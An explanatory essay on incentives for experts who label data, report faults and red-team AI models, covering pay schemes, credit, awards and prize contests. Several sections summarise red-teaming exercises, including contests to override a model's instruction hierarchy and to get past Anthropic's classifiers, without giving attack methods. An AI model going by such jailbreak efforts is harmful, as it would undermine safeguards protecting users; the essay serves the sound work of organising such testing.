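*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) gives their second explanation, which is about reputation. Suppose the obstetrician values her reputation at $75 when colleagues are sure that she reports faults because she cares about patients. The developer then starts paying $20 a report, which attracts people who only want the money, until they write a third of all reports. Her colleagues can no longer tell why she reports faults. If they now think there is a two-thirds chance that she cares, her reputation is worth $50 to her, and the $20 payment doesn't make up for the $25 she has lost.

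This second mechanism works only when other people know about the work. A contractor who can't tell anyone about her work can't harm her reputation by taking money for it, so crowding out should be weaker in the paid market than in a public programme where volunteers see one another's reports. Pay is also more likely to increase effort when people would not do the work for its own sake, when the sum is large enough to matter to them, and when trying harder improves the result. Hillenbrand's hate-speech labellers fit this pattern, since far more of them accepted an extra batch when it came with a bonus.

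For the labetalol report, a $10 gift card is probably the worst choice. The developer should either pay for the hour or ask for help without offering money.

### Does paying people spoil human data?

Santy and colleagues describe crowding out on data platforms as a cycle. As people lose interest in the work, the platforms raise pay and tighten control to maintain quality, and contributors respond by looking for shortcuts, such as having an AI system answer for them. Splitting work into small, repetitive pieces makes this worse. The researchers suggest using money sparingly, to get people started, and designing tasks that people find worth doing, including games.

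Part of this fits what happened at Mercor. Katya enjoyed writing rubrics until the targets tightened, and the retail expert turned to chatbots under pressure. But pay on these projects fell, whereas the argument predicts a rise. The retail expert could also have turned to chatbots without losing interest in the work, because her employer wanted an eight-hour task done in three and a half hours. To separate the two explanations, a vendor could vary pay and time targets independently across randomly chosen groups and compare the quality of their rubrics. None of the evidence that Santy and colleagues describe comes from such a test.

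Their main experimental example is a study of preschool children who already liked drawing. Those who had expected a reward later drew less in their free time than the others, and their rewarded drawings were rated slightly worse. The result is relevant to volunteers who already report faults, because a temporary bonus could leave a programme with fewer reports after the bonus ends than before it began. It is less relevant to doctors who would never have written a 42-item rubric for free.

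The comparison with Wikipedia and Reddit has a similar weakness, because people there choose their own subjects, while a developer may need 200 cases about twin pregnancies by March. Santy and colleagues also tie data quality to "naturalness", meaning behaviour that isn't shaped by artificial rewards. That may be a good standard for ordinary conversation, but a natural answer about a drug dose can still be wrong.

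*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) varied the pay for simple tasks on the labour market Mechanical Turk. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. The study has nonetheless been cited as evidence that higher pay improves quality.

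The evidence supports Santy and colleagues' claims about control more than their claims about money. A programme can pay experts well without spoiling their data, but it shouldn't expect a higher rate to make up for targets that prevent careful work.

### Choosing between hourly pay, piece rates, retainers and guaranteed hours

A piece rate pays for each finished item. A retainer pays an expert to be available, usually with a further fee when the programme calls on her. With guaranteed hours, the programme pays for a minimum amount of time even if it has no tasks.

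| Scheme | What it rewards | How it fails | How the failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay | Time on the clock | Slow work or, under strict targets, hidden overtime | Times rise without better results, or bunch just below the target |
| Piece rate | Finished items | Experts choose easy cases and write thin rubrics | Hard cases stay in the queue, and rubrics become alike |
| Retainer | Availability | Experts promise the same hours to several clients | Replies slow down and more calls go unanswered |
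| Guaranteed hours | Staying with the project | The programme pays for idle time or invents tasks | Paid hours rise faster than usable work |

Contractors hired at an hourly rate may in effect be on a piece rate. If the obstetrician earns $150 an hour but risks losing her place when a rubric takes more than three and a half hours, she earns $525 a rubric however long it takes. A programme that wants the benefits of hourly pay has to let difficult cases take longer. It can ask a few trusted experts to time themselves on a sample, with no penalty for being slow, and compare their times with everyone else's.

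Piece rates work well when bad work is easy to see. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, a car windscreen replacement company, as it moved its installers from hourly pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half the increase came from the same people working faster, and the rest largely from the company attracting and keeping faster installers. An installer whose windscreen broke had to replace it in his own time, which kept quality up.

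At $300 a rubric, a routine case that takes an hour and a half pays the obstetrician $200 an hour. The case of twins, pre-eclampsia and asthma might take her four hours and pay $75 an hour, which is less than her time is worth, so she and her colleagues will leave it to someone else. The programme could set a higher price for such cases, based on how long they took in a trial. A quota may also help, since Mason and Watts found that paying for a completed set of tasks produced better work at lower cost than paying for each one. Accuracy bonuses can discourage incomplete rubrics only if the programme can check them reliably, and a missing item can go unnoticed until a model gives dangerous advice. Prizes leave most entrants unpaid for their time.

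Retainers suit specialists whom a programme needs rarely but urgently. For example, a programme could pay five obstetricians $30 an hour each to be on call for 10 hours a month, and $150 for each hour they work. The on-call pay would total $1,500 a month. Katya and her colleagues were available in much the same way without being paid for it, because they were competing for tasks and needed the money. Without a retainer, a busy obstetrician would miss a message about a task.

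Fining experts a small amount for missing a call may be unwise. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A retained expert could treat a $20 fine the same way, so if she keeps missing calls, it would be better to offer the retainer to someone else.

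Guaranteed hours most directly address the sudden stops, and people will accept lower pay for predictability. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, offered applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of wages and conditions. On average, applicants would give up 20% of their wages to avoid schedules set by their employer at short notice. Obstetricians may value predictability differently, but the same discount would let a programme offer $120 an hour with guaranteed hours instead of $150 without them.

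If the vendor then has useful work for 80% of the guaranteed time, each useful hour costs $150, the same as before. At 60%, each costs $200. The vendor can raise this share by guaranteeing fewer hours than it expects to need and adding more when a batch arrives. The higher cost may still be worthwhile given the cost of replacing people who leave.

The programme can also plan for gaps between batches of rubric tasks. While the developer trains its model on one batch and decides what to order next, the obstetrician could spend her guaranteed hours on fault reports and red-teaming. She would then be paid for writing the labetalol report instead of losing $150 in earnings. She needs to know in advance that the contract covers both kinds of work, and the programme needs to keep a list of faults ready for when the rubric tasks stop.

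## Giving credit, authorship and awards

An hour of the obstetrician's time costs a developer $150. Giving her credit can cost much less, since the developer may only have to add her name to a report. Credit is C in the participation condition, and its value depends on who sees her name and what they can conclude from it.

### Why an expert might want credit

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argued that skilled programmers wrote software that anyone could use for free partly because the work signals ability to employers. An outsider can read the code, see who wrote each part, and judge how hard the problem was and how well the programmer solved it. When a company keeps its code private, outsiders mostly see the finished product. Lerner and Tirole argue that people have more reason to signal when the right audience can see the result, when effort strongly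 affects it, and when it reveals a lot about talent.

Suppose a promotion would be worth $40,000 to the obstetrician, and being named on a published safety report would raise her chance of getting it by two percentage points. Her C is then $800, which covers ten hours of her time at $80 an hour.

The hiring committee also needs a reason to think the credit was hard to earn. Suppose half of the applicants are excellent at judging medical advice, and a programme names 40% of the excellent ones and 10% of the others. A committee that sees an applicant's name on the report can raise its estimate that she is excellent from 50% to 80%. If the programme accepts almost any contribution, and names 60% of the excellent applicants and 50% of the others, the estimate rises only to about 55%. A developer that gives credit freely to attract more experts therefore makes the credit less valuable to the best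 of them.

Experts may care about their standing among peers even when it doesn't affect their employment. The obstetrician may like other obstetricians to know that she found the labetalol fault, and a pseudonym is enough if they know her by it. But if they think AI threatens their jobs, being known as one of its trainers could lower her standing somewhat, so a developer should probably make public credit optional. Credit for finding dangerous advice seems less likely to cause resentment.

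Proof that the developer used an expert's work can matter to her even if no one else sees it. If she learns that her report led to a repair, she knows her time made a difference and has more reason to write another.

### What awards did for Wikipedia's editors

Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so an award there does little for anyone's career. One award is the barnstar, an image that one editor posts on another's page to show appreciation. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, sampled 200 editors from the most productive 1%, none of whom had received a barnstar before. They gave barnstars to a random 100 and followed all 200 for 90 days.

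"Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production" reports that giving Wikipedia editors an award called a barnstar raised their median output by 60%, relative to each editor's output in the previous month. The size of the effect is slightly unclear. Median output was 2.94 times the earlier month's for recipients and 2.21 times for the others, a gap of 33%. The gap is 60% only if both totals include the earlier month and you subtract it. Both groups slowed down after the experiment began, so the award made the decline smaller. Of the 19 editors who stopped altogether, 5 had received a barnstar and 14 had not.

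Twelve recipients of the first award later got barnstars from other editors, compared with two people in the control group. Those twelve had not been more productive than the other recipients beforehand, so the first award apparently made later ones more likely regardless of the work. A programme that lets experts nominate one another should expect the same effect, and could hide names and past awards from the judges who assess reports.

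*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested an award for newcomers to German-language Wikipedia. Every month for 11 months, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers, then drew 150 winners at random from the remaining newcomers. The award, given in the name of a group of respected editors, was a picture of an edelweiss on the winner's page and a place on a public list. The final analysis included 1,617 winners and 2,390 other newcomers.

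In the following month, 42% of the winners were active, compared with 35% of the others. The margin of error on that gap is about 3 points. When Gallus left out edits to the award's page and people's own pages, where winners might just have been thanking people, the gap was still 5 points. It shrank to about 3 points by the second quarter, stayed there until the end of the year, and then became too small to distinguish from chance. Some winners received further awards in the first six months, which may have helped sustain the effect.

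An effect of 7 percentage points means that about 14 awards keep one more newcomer active for the next month. That is a good return, since the award is only a picture of a flower. The winners also did more of the dull work. For example, 19% took part in discussions on talk pages, where editors coordinate, compared with 13% of the others. Gallus thinks the award may have made people feel that they belonged. She also lists reputation, recognition and the sense that somebody was evaluating their work as possible reasons, and the experiment can't separate these.

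An earlier follow-up study by Restivo and van de Rijt suggested that awards could be counterproductive for editors who were not yet established, but Gallus's results for newcomers contradict this. The award in her study came from a recognised group that published a list of winners, and she suggests that a meaningful sign of appreciation can work where a casual one fails.

Her method would be hard to copy in a small expert programme. The announcement didn't say that she chose the winners by lot, and the newcomers who missed out probably never knew the award existed. Twenty obstetricians working together would all know who had been passed over, and they would feel foolish if they discovered that a prize for clinical judgement had been awarded by lot. The programme would have to judge the work properly, and could avoid some disappointment by recognising everyone who meets a published standard.

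### Economists who agreed to help, and those who did

Wikipedia's editors had already chosen to contribute, but a developer usually has to persuade experts who haven't. Chen, Farzan and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this, described in *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2024). According to their 2020 draft, they emailed 3,974 academic economists in 2016 and asked each to spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on a few Wikipedia articles in their field. The economists could type their comments into a box beside the article, so they didn't have to learn how to edit Wikipedia.

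Every email said that an average Wikipedia article gets 426 views a month, and half added that the recommended articles had more than 1,000. The researchers also varied the personal benefits they mentioned. A third of the emails mentioned none, a third said the articles might cite the economist's own research, and a third said this and also promised a public acknowledgement on a page used by Wikipedia's economics editors.

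Among the 3,346 people who opened the email, these shares said yes, as Chen, Farzan and colleagues report in the published paper's *Electronic Companion*:

| | No personal benefit mentioned | Articles might cite her research | Might cite her research, plus acknowledgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average readership | 44.8% | 49.0% | 47.8% |
| High readership | 44.9% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

Telling people about the larger readership made no difference by itself. Mentioning their own research helped slightly, and promising to acknowledge them as well did not help further. Even the largest rise, about 6 points, could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

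In the draft, the researchers suggested that the mention of research might work as a private benefit, because economists like being cited. In the published version, they treat it instead as a sign that the article matches the economist's expertise. Both explanations may be true. Among people who had been told only about average readership, those who expected to see their research cited put nearly three times as many references to their own work in their comments.

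Of the 1,603 economists who agreed, only 512 commented on anything, which is 32% of them and 13% of everyone invited. At that 13% rate, an obstetrics programme that needed 50 doctors to contribute would have to invite about 390. None of the messages had a clear effect on how many people commented, how much they wrote or how good it was. A programme that tests its invitations by counting replies could easily choose the wrong one.

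A close match between the article and the economist's research was a better predictor of useful work. Chen and colleagues measured the match by comparing the words in the article with those in the economist's abstracts. Among people who had agreed to help, comments were about 18% longer when the match was one standard deviation closer, and the comments they submitted also got better ratings. The researchers did not assign good and bad matches at random, so something else could explain part of this. But someone who knows a subject well probably needs less time to find a mistake. The University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content*, a summary of the experiment, adds that experts may enjoy reading about their own subject and care more about whether the public gets it right.

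The obstetrician will probably contribute more after an email about "an answer on labetalol for a patient with twins and asthma" than after one about "improving medical AI". The programme should also send her that answer first, because following such a specific invitation with questions about hip replacements would waste her interest.

Among the economists who commented, those promised an acknowledgement wrote better comments, according to trained student raters. But the difference disappears when the analysis includes everyone who received an email, so the promise may have affected which economists commented without improving anyone's comments.

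The thank-you page was also a weak form of credit, because it was for Wikipedia's volunteer editors and a committee deciding on an economist's promotion would have had little reason to look at it. By Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, recognition from the wrong audience shouldn't be worth much. The experiment therefore suggests that a developer can expect little from a thank-you page, but it doesn't show what authorship of a scientific paper would do.

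### When developers worked for the counter

Employers look at some public records of contributions. For example, hiring managers sometimes check a candidate's profile on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. Until 2016, each profile showed the person's current and longest "streaks", or runs of consecutive days on which they had contributed something.

GitHub removed both streak counters without warning on 19 May 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change. Long streaks became less common, weekend activity fell relative to weekday activity, and developers had fewer days with exactly one contribution. Some developers who had publicly set out to contribute for 100 days in a row gave up.

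People had probably been making small contributions on Sundays to stop the counter resetting to zero. Moldon and colleagues suspect that these contributions weren't very productive, though they did not assess the quality of the code. The counter didn't matter equally to everyone. Developers in China kept up their streaks at a similar rate after GitHub removed it, and people with streaks of more than 200 days did not abandon them straight away. GitHub kept its calendar of each person's daily activity, so the change shows the effect of removing the counters, not of removing public records in general.

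If an oversight programme displayed how many days in a row each obstetrician had reported a fault, it would invite filler reports. Counting reports is only a little better, because an obstetrician could split one fault into five reports. The programme could instead count the repairs that follow from her reports, but then she would have less reason to report faults that are hard to repair. It may be best to display a few reports that other experts found valuable, explain what each one uncovered, and leave out the totals.

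### Co-authorship for people who write test questions

Authorship is a form of credit that academics' employers already recognise, and several AI projects have offered it to people who write test questions. BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for language models published in 2022, made contributors of accepted tasks co-authors of its paper. It has 204 tasks and about 450 authors from 132 institutions. Contributors submitted their tasks on GitHub and reviewers discussed them in public, so an employer could look up what a particular author had done.

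Humanity's Last Exam, a test organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, made a similar offer in 2024. The organisers wanted questions at the limit of human knowledge that AI systems couldn't answer. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author, and the best 550 questions also won cash. The 2025 paper of the same name describes more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. About 13,000 questions that the AI systems couldn't answer went on to human reviewers, and the final version has 2,500. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed.

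That is an impressive response, but we can't tell how much they valued authorship, because everyone could also hope for a prize and no one varied the two offers at random. But only 550 questions could win money, so most of the accepted ones earned authorship alone.

Many of the exam's answers were doubtful. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers then commissioned a review, which put the figure at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

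The rule that AI systems had to get a question wrong makes such mistakes more common among the accepted questions. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question, and 50 of the questions come with a wrong answer. If the AI systems fail 20% of the other 950, 190 of those get through. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also get through, because a system that answers correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% of submissions to about 21% of accepted questions.

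Reviewers could have caught more of these errors, but FutureHouse points out that the instructions didn't require them to verify a question's reasoning fully if it would take more than five minutes. To become an author, a contributor had to write a question that the AI systems got wrong and that passed a fairly quick review, and a trick question could do both. Offering cash on the same terms would have had the same effect. A programme could give authorship only after a second expert has worked out the answer without seeing the first expert's, and could make the second expert an author too. That would roughly double the expert time each question needs, but finding out later that a fifth of the test is wrong would be worse.

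Because the paper has nearly 1,000 authors, a hiring committee also can't tell much from a name on the list. An obstetrician who wrote 30 excellent questions looks the same as someone who wrote one. The paper could state how many questions each person wrote and how many they checked, though publishing the first number could tempt people to write more and worse questions, much as the streak counters tempted programmers. Naming the author beside each published question lets readers judge the work for themselves.

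### What credit can survive when the client is secret

Confidential contracts remove most of this value. An employer can't inspect a rubric that the obstetrician wrote for an unnamed client, so she loses almost all of the $800 she might have gained from a published report. Her colleagues can't admire the work either, and she may not even know whether the client used it. If she tells a hiring committee that she trains AI for a company she can't name, the committee learns only that a vendor once hired her.

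Some kinds of credit remain possible:

| Credit | What stays secret | What it can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate from the vendor, stating her field and the standard of her work | Client and content | Help her get better-paid projects and, if the standard is well known, impress employers |
| Name in a list published with the model | Who contributed what | Show employers that she took part |
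| Award inside the programme, under a pseudonym | Her name and the client | Give her standing among fellow contributors |
| Private message that the developer used a rubric or repaired a fault | Everything, from the public | Show her that the work mattered |
| Public report after the developer repairs the fault | Details that would help someone misuse the model | Let employers and colleagues judge the work |

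Gallus's experiment makes the pseudonymous award more promising, because her winners could not expect the award to help their careers. But she studied volunteers in a community with public discussions, so a vendor whose contractors never meet would first have to give them a place to see one another's work.

AI developers can easily credit experts by publishing a list of their names. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), which described the model's risks, thanked outside red-teamers by name and said that taking part didn't mean they endorsed the company's plans. That disclaimer is useful for a doctor who wants credit for finding dangerous advice in a model's answers but doesn't want her colleagues to think she approves of the product.

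A certificate of work quality would most help contractors who move between projects. It would have to be based on something more informative than hours worked. For example, a vendor could certify that a panel of obstetricians had checked a random sample of a contractor's rubrics and placed her in the top tenth. The vendor may hesitate to issue the certificate, since rivals could use it to recruit her. A professional society could run the assessment instead, or the contract could require the vendor to provide the certificate from the start.

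When developers accept a safety report, they could set a date for publishing it, perhaps 90 days after the repair. If they decide later, they can always find a reason to keep an embarrassing fault private. The obstetrician should be able to read the final version before publication, because a careless summary under her name could harm the reputation she hoped to improve.

### A trial of credit for building AI coworkers

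Unlike these experiments, a trial that began in July 2026 offers people credit for teaching an AI system that might compete with them. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) describe the trial in their registration, *Creating AI Coworkers*. A large consulting firm is inviting about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create "AI coworkers", AI agents that are each trained on one employee's knowledge. The firm is running the experiment and will share the data with the researchers.

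A random half of the teams can receive credit for what they create. The credit includes recognition, better chances of promotion, and intellectual property that employees can keep if they leave. The other half aren't eligible and don't hear about the offer.

The firm is also telling a random half of employees that it may merge similar AI coworkers. Those eligible for credit would share it in proportion to their contributions. It is telling the other half that it will keep similar AI coworkers separate, so their creators will compete to have the best one.

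The main outcome is whether employees sign up. Employees also say how their decision would depend on the number of colleagues with similar knowledge who signed up. The researchers hope to see how much effort people put into the training and who they want to have access to the result. The sign-up period was due to end on 6 August, but the trial runs until July 2027, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

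If credit raises sign-ups, firms will have good evidence that they can offset some of the fear of replacement, but they won't know which part of the offer worked. The professionals who shared their knowledge with AI in Song's experiment said they wanted credit for reuse, but the consultants are also being offered a form of intellectual property ownership, and some may care only about that. A programme that offered only recognition might have a much smaller effect.

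If the trial finds that credit makes no difference, employees may expect to lose more than a promotion is worth, or they may doubt that the firm will keep its promise. The trial may also be too small to detect the effect. The researchers expect only 10–20% of employees to answer the survey, which is 500 to 1,000 people. If about half sign up, the margin of error on a comparison between two equal groups would be roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. It would be wider for credit because members of a team tend to resemble one another.

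Credit could also raise sign-ups without improving the AI coworkers. Two-thirds of the economists who agreed to help Wikipedia did nothing. A consultant who wants the recognition can sign up, supply some old slides and keep her best methods to herself. The measures of effort and access will therefore be more useful than the sign-up rate for detecting withholding.

Merging experts' work can attract more sign-ups than having them compete, but lose the best expert. Suppose credit for an AI coworker that handles tax questions is worth $3,000, and three consultants could build one. If they merge their work, the strongest would contribute half and get $1,500, and the others would get $750 each. If they compete, the strongest has an 80% chance of winning and expects $2,400, while each of the others has a 10% chance and expects $300. If building one takes time worth $2,000 to the strongest and $500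 to each of the others, only the two weaker consultants sign up under merging, and only the strongest signs up under competition. The firm has asked employees whether they think their expertise is unique, so the researchers may be able to check whether this happens.

The answers that depend on colleagues' choices could be the most useful to a new programme. In the model from *Labor as Capital*, an employee has less to protect once others have revealed most of what she knows. If the consultants think this way, more of them will sign up when many similar colleagues do. A programme could then give most of its credit to the first few experts in each field and expect others to follow. If they prefer to sign up when few others do, they probably value being the only source, and the programme would have to keep offering credit to later recruits.

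## Running prizes and bounties for red-teaming

Experts who enter a red-teaming contest may spend weeks on it and win nothing, just like a consultant who competes to build the firm's best AI coworker. A contest has a closing date and pays the best entrants. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid fault, but usually only the first person to report a fault is paid, so bounty hunters compete too.

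### What rivals do to effort

The standard contest model comes from Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of everything the entrants spend, counting their time as money. If an obstetrician spends x, her rivals together spend Y, and the prize is V, she expects to gain

V × x/(x + Y) − x

Another dollar raises her chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so she keeps adding dollars until V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal entrants, her rivals spend (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

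x = V(n − 1)/n²

She wins one time in n, so her expected gain is V/n − V(n − 1)/n², which simplifies to V/n². For a prize of $100,000:

| Entrants | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 7 | $12,245 | $85,714 | $2,041 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

When more people enter, the developer gets more work for the same prize, and each entrant can expect a smaller share of it. At $80 an hour, one of ten entrants puts in about 112 hours and has a 90% chance of earning nothing. The vendor, at $150 an hour, would have paid her almost $17,000 for the same time. If she entered ten such contests against the same nine rivals, she would have a 35% chance of winning none. The developer may get $90,000 worth of work from the first contest, but few of the ten may enter again.

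Entry costs limit how many experts take part. Suppose each obstetrician must first spend $2,000 worth of time reading the rules and learning how the system works. An eighth entrant would reduce each person's expected gain before that cost to $1,562, so at most seven enter, each with an expected gain of $41 after the cost. The developer could attract three more by refunding the $2,000, but it would pay a total of $20,000 in refunds to the ten entrants for an extra $4,286 of work. A refund makes more sense with entry capped at seven, where it raises each person's expected gain from $41 to $2,041 and gives her a reason to return.

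Splitting the contest has a similar effect. If the developer puts ten obstetricians into five pairs, with each pair competing for $20,000, each obstetrician does $5,000 worth of work and expects to net $5,000. That is five times what each expected to net in the single contest, but the developer gets $50,000 worth of work instead of $90,000. Splitting is more attractive to a developer that will need the same ten people next year.

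Real entrants also differ in skill. Suppose two obstetricians compete for $100,000, and one gets three times as much done per dollar as the other. In the model, each spends $18,750, down from the $25,000 each would spend if they were equally skilled. The stronger one has a 75% chance of winning and an expected gain of $56,250, compared with $6,250 for her rival. A famous red-teamer may therefore bring a contest publicity but reduce the work everyone does, which is a reason to group entrants by skill.

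### Evidence from 9,661 software contests

TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions, already groups entrants into two divisions by skill. In its regular contests, everyone in a division has 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. TopCoder splits the several hundred entrants into "rooms" of at most 20, partly so that the size of the crowd doesn't put people off, and they compete for prizes mainly within their own room. After trying other methods, TopCoder began assigning people to rooms at random in 2004.

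Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compared people who worked on the same problem against different numbers of rivals, using data from 9,661 contests on 645 problems. Scores fell across the whole range when a contest had more people, as the theory predicts. But the best score fell less than the others, because each extra person was another chance of an unusually good solution.

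Adding rivals reduced effort but brought more attempts, and the net effect depended on the problem. About half of the problems drew on more than one area of knowledge, such as graph theory and text processing, so it was less obvious how to approach them. On these problems, more rivals improved the best solution and discouraged people less. On more routine problems, the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of extra attempts. Earlier theorists had mostly advised restricting entry, and some had put the ideal number of competitors at two.

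The same trade-off applies to a hidden medical fault. Suppose each tester has a 10% chance of finding it when there are two testers, but only a 5% chance when there are ten, because each tries less hard. The chance that at least one tester finds it is 19% with two testers and 40% with ten. Any competent obstetrician can check 200 drug doses against a reference table, so for that job the developer would do better to pay one or two people to be careful.

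A red-teaming programme has a further reason to invite many people, because its organisers want to find every serious fault, whereas TopCoder's clients need only the best program. But the TopCoder evidence comes from rooms of up to 20 people competing for 75 minutes, where effort is mostly concentration. It can't show whether 2,000 testers are better than 200, or whether doctors would give up clinic time for a small chance of a prize.

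### How recent exercises paid their testers

In 2026, OpenAI used a shared prize pool to test how well a model followed its highest-priority instructions when someone tried to override them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 127 remote workers in the United States. About half had bachelor's degrees, and the others' education ranged from a high-school diploma to a PhD. Each person took on ten assignments, each pairing one of three versions of the system with one of 19 types of task. A computer program determined whether each attempt succeeded.

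The workers received base pay. OpenAI also put $30 into a pot for every person on an assignment, and those who succeeded split the pot. Most assignments had 17 people, so the pot was usually $510. Each successful person earns more when the task is harder, because fewer people share the pot. Against the original model, 36.2% of people succeeded, so about six would share the pot and get $85 each. Against the version with the strongest protection, 7.1% succeeded, so one person would typically get the whole pot.

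People made an average of 33 attempts per task on the original model and 52 on the retrained one. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of greater effort, which may be partly right. But testers who succeed early have no reason to keep trying, so the average would rise on a harder target even if nobody was more determined. When the researchers added a monitor that made success even rarer, attempts fell to 43, perhaps because some people gave up.

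Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held a much larger public event with the UK's AI Security Institute in the spring of 2025. Zou and colleagues describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by testing 22 AI models in 44 scenarios. AI judges, backed by human reviewers, assessed the results. The entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The models' developers therefore learned of each success for less than $3 in prize money, though many of these must have been variations on one another.

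A prize competition may pay very few of the people who enter. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public test of its *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters meant to block dangerous requests. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get past eight levels of protection. Four people passed all eight and shared $55,000, while the other 335 earned nothing. The prize money averaged about $15 per hour across all entrants, a tenth of the obstetrician's rate.

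A few people can make most of the attempts even without a prize. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers test Anthropic's early models, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the nearly 39,000 attempts. Attempts aren't the same as useful findings, but a programme should identify its most active contributors before it changes its prizes, because an average across all entrants would hide their departure.

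An obstetric exercise would depend on professional judgement in a way that none of these did. A program can check whether a model revealed a password, but a clinician has to decide whether advice about labetalol was dangerous or only cautious. A medical contest therefore needs a budget for judges as well as prizes.

### What experts leave out, hold back or send twice

Announcing a contest gives experts a reason to withhold the faults they find until it opens. Suppose the obstetrician finds a dangerous answer in March. The developer's standing bounty would pay her $500 now, but a contest in June will pay $2,000. She can expect to earn more by waiting unless there is more than a 75% chance that someone else will report the fault first. Patients could receive the dangerous answer for three more months. The developer can prevent this by paying contest rates for any fault reported after the announcement.

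Rivalry also stops people from building on each other's work. In OpenAI's exercise, a sole winner who helped one colleague succeed would have cut her own payment from $510 to $255. Guo and colleagues wanted this effect because they were measuring what individuals could do. A programme meant to repair faults might let two experts file a joint report, since an obstetrician may notice that an answer is wrong but need an anaesthetist to explain how it could kill someone.

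Paying only for the first report leads experts to rush and leaves those who come second unpaid. Duplicate reports are still useful, because if ten obstetricians independently find the labetalol fault, ordinary users are probably meeting it too. The developer could split the payment among everyone who reports the fault before it announces the repair, but then an expert could collect more by reporting under false identities. If three experts split $600, each gets $200, but if one of them also reports from two extra accounts, that expert gets $360. Splitting works best when the developer has verified each expert's identity, which it must do anyway if it wants to know that they are doctors.

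A flat price per report encourages people to look for easy faults, just as a piece rate encourages them to write easy rubrics. If a reporter can earn $200 for a trivial fault that takes an hour to find, a serious one that takes ten hours would have to pay $2,000 to be equally attractive. But if payment rises with severity, reporters have a reason to exaggerate. LWN, a news site about open-source software, relays a complaint that every report is labelled "critical". Someone other than the reporter should therefore rate the severity, using examples published in advance.

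The rules also influence where people look for faults. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and incentives included fixed pay, prizes and appeals to contribute to safety. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. It succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. The experiment involved no people or money, so it is weak evidence of how doctors would respond. But a contest that offers prizes only for finding wrong doses may well miss faults in the advice on when to operate.

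### curl's bounty and the reports that came without one

The curl project produces free software for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. It ran a bounty programme for security flaws from April 2019, funded by an outside organisation. The programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, according to curl founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se.

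For years, roughly 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that AI systems had made up. According to an estimate on daniel.haxx.se, each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours each. If checking a report takes three and a half people an hour, finding one real vulnerability takes about 23 person-hours at a 15% rate and 70 at 5%.

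Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies, LWN reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked to a degree. He decided against an entry fee because international payments are troublesome and a fee would deter people with real findings. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

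Reports to curl fell sharply at first, perhaps partly because the project had also changed where people had to send them. They then rose again, though curl was offering no money. By May the project was getting more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). This time most were accurate. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's April post. When a reader on social media asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

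Closing the bounty may have removed some bad reports, but better AI seems to explain most of the improvement. The accurate reports were harder to handle because the team could not dismiss them. Maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief and the risk that people had saved up findings and would send them all in August, with more duplicates than usual.

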